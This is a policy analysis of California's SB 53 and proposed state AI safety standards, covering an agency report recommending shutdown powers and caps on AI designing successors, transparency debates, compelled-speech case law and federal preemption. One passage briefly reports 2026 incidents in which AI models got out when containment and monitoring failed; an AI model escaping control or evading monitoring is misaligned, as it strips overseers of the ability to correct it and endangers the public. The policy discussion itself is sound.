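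The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testing and verification would continue through training, development and deployment. The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The report also recommends emergency shutdown powers and the authority to cap AI systems' work on designing their successors. *Newsom*, from the campaign site AI Special Session, objects that the report does not recommend imposing such a cap immediately.

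State standards would make vague frameworks less harmful, because a company's duties would no longer come mainly from its own text. For example, the state might forbid a company to release any model that solves half of a secret set of hacking tasks until a verifier has tested the model's safeguards. The company would have to obey this rule however vague its framework was.

Some supporters' reactions add detail about the report. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says the report proposes the authority to require corrective action. Depending on how the legislature drafted it, this could let officials send back an inadequate framework, as bank regulators do with resolution plans. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, supports a proposal to cover companies that invest heavily in AI research, whatever their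 revenue. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Having the state choose them and charge developers a fee would remove the main weakness of the Illinois audits.

None of these proposals binds developers yet. The legislature would have to grant the powers, and then someone would have to write the standards. AVERI and AI Special Session want Newsom to call lawmakers back before he leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the legislature on "robust standards" and independent verification.

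The most serious objection is that officials may not know what to require. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, accepts that safety standards could be important but is "skeptical that policymakers could design" good ones. Even METR struggled to write measurable tiers, and legislators are unlikely to do better. A bad standard would be worse than none if it made companies spend their limited testing time on a useless test.

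This objection is stronger for some standards than for others. Nobody knows exactly which test score means that a model could help a terrorist make a virus, but engineers can already keep a register of every copy of a model's weights. The state could start with security and the timing of tests. It would also have to write its rules precisely, since a rule requiring only "reasonable safeguards" would be as hard to check as the frameworks it was meant to improve.

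### Whether transparency is enough for now

John Bailey's October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute favors starting with transparency because the technology changes quickly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to show lawmakers which of the companies' own methods are worth requiring.

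This is a good argument for letting companies experiment. A mandatory template in 2025 might have prevented both Meta's staged cyber tests and Anthropic's promise about its filters. But lawmakers can learn from these experiments only if companies disclose them, and they can't compare thresholds that companies describe as "appropriate". Anyone who supports transparency for Bailey's reason should therefore want companies to state their own tests and results in detail. His argument counts against requiring a common test, but hardly against requiring each company to publish the test it already uses.

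Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers SB 53 too weak even as a disclosure law. It criticized the lack of outside verification and quoted Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". ARI's conditions for a federal law include safety standards "not set by developers alone".

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, mainly about how long to wait before adding binding standards. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen outside assessment and incident reporting. The 2026 hacking incidents are a reason to move sooner, because some of the hypothetical risks became real. They are weaker evidence for more detailed frameworks, because the models got out when containment and monitoring failed, and a more precise document would not by itself have stopped the models.

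### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, courts are fairly lenient when a state requires businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. They are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject. The state must then usually show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

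In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a state law that required large social media platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. California argued that it was only asking for transparency. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because a platform would have to take a position on controversial categories that the state had chosen. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

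A few weeks earlier, the same court had decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a case closer to AI frameworks. It concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess how their products might harm children and plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it forced businesses to give opinions about harm, even though the assessments would have gone to the state rather than the public. A frontier framework is also an account of how a company's product might cause harm and what the company will do about it.

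California would have good answers if a developer challenged SB 53 on this ground. The law in *NetChoice* pushed companies toward censorship because the feared harm came largely from children seeing lawful content. An SB 53 framework deals with mass deaths, cyberattacks and models that escape control. Preventing these is among the strongest interests a state can have, and much of a framework's content is factual.

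A California law demanding more detail would be safest from a First Amendment challenge if it required only facts, such as which test result would make a company delay a release. Requiring a company to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable would compel it to give an opinion. A duty to justify risk tiers, like the one in the EU Code, would therefore carry more legal risk in California, and so might a template that made companies discuss risks they consider imaginary. A rule that requires a company to run a test or encrypt its weights mainly regulates conduct, which the First Amendment protects much less than speech. California might therefore find state safety standards easier to defend against a speech challenge than a duty to write fuller explanations, although the standards would interfere more with how companies work.

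In December 2025, xAI sued to challenge a different California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued, among other things, that the law compels speech, and a federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026. The ruling is encouraging for factual disclosure duties, but a list of data sources involves less opinion than an assessment of catastrophic risk. No developer appears to have brought a compelled-speech challenge against SB 53.

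### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws by passing its own. It came closest to doing so in mid-2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so President Trump's order of December 2025 works indirectly. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information, and started a process that could lead to a federal disclosure standard preempting conflicting state ones.

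As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law displacing the state laws, and SB 53 remains in force. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI. It also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, reflected in the three states' acts and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

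In November, Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If Congress copied SB 53 as a floor, every large developer would have to describe its approach, and states could still require audits or test results. If Congress copied it as a ceiling, no state could demand more than SB 53's "describes how" standard, so New York could no longer require developers to describe their approach "in detail", and Illinois probably could no longer require audits.

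There is still a reasonable case for a single national rule, because a developer may soon face New York's definition of detail, Illinois's auditors and California's baseline for the same model. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 partly because they could add to regulatory fragmentation. To limit this, SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept suitable audits done for other purposes. OpenAI supported both bills but, as Xinhua reports, also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Such requirements could demand much more than SB 53 does, depending on what Congress put in them.

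Even without a federal law, the prospect of one makes state officials' work harder. New York's new office could spend a year defining "in detail", only for Congress or a court to void the definition. But if officials waited, companies would keep publishing frameworks under the present wording, and each vague one that went unchallenged would make the next look more normal.
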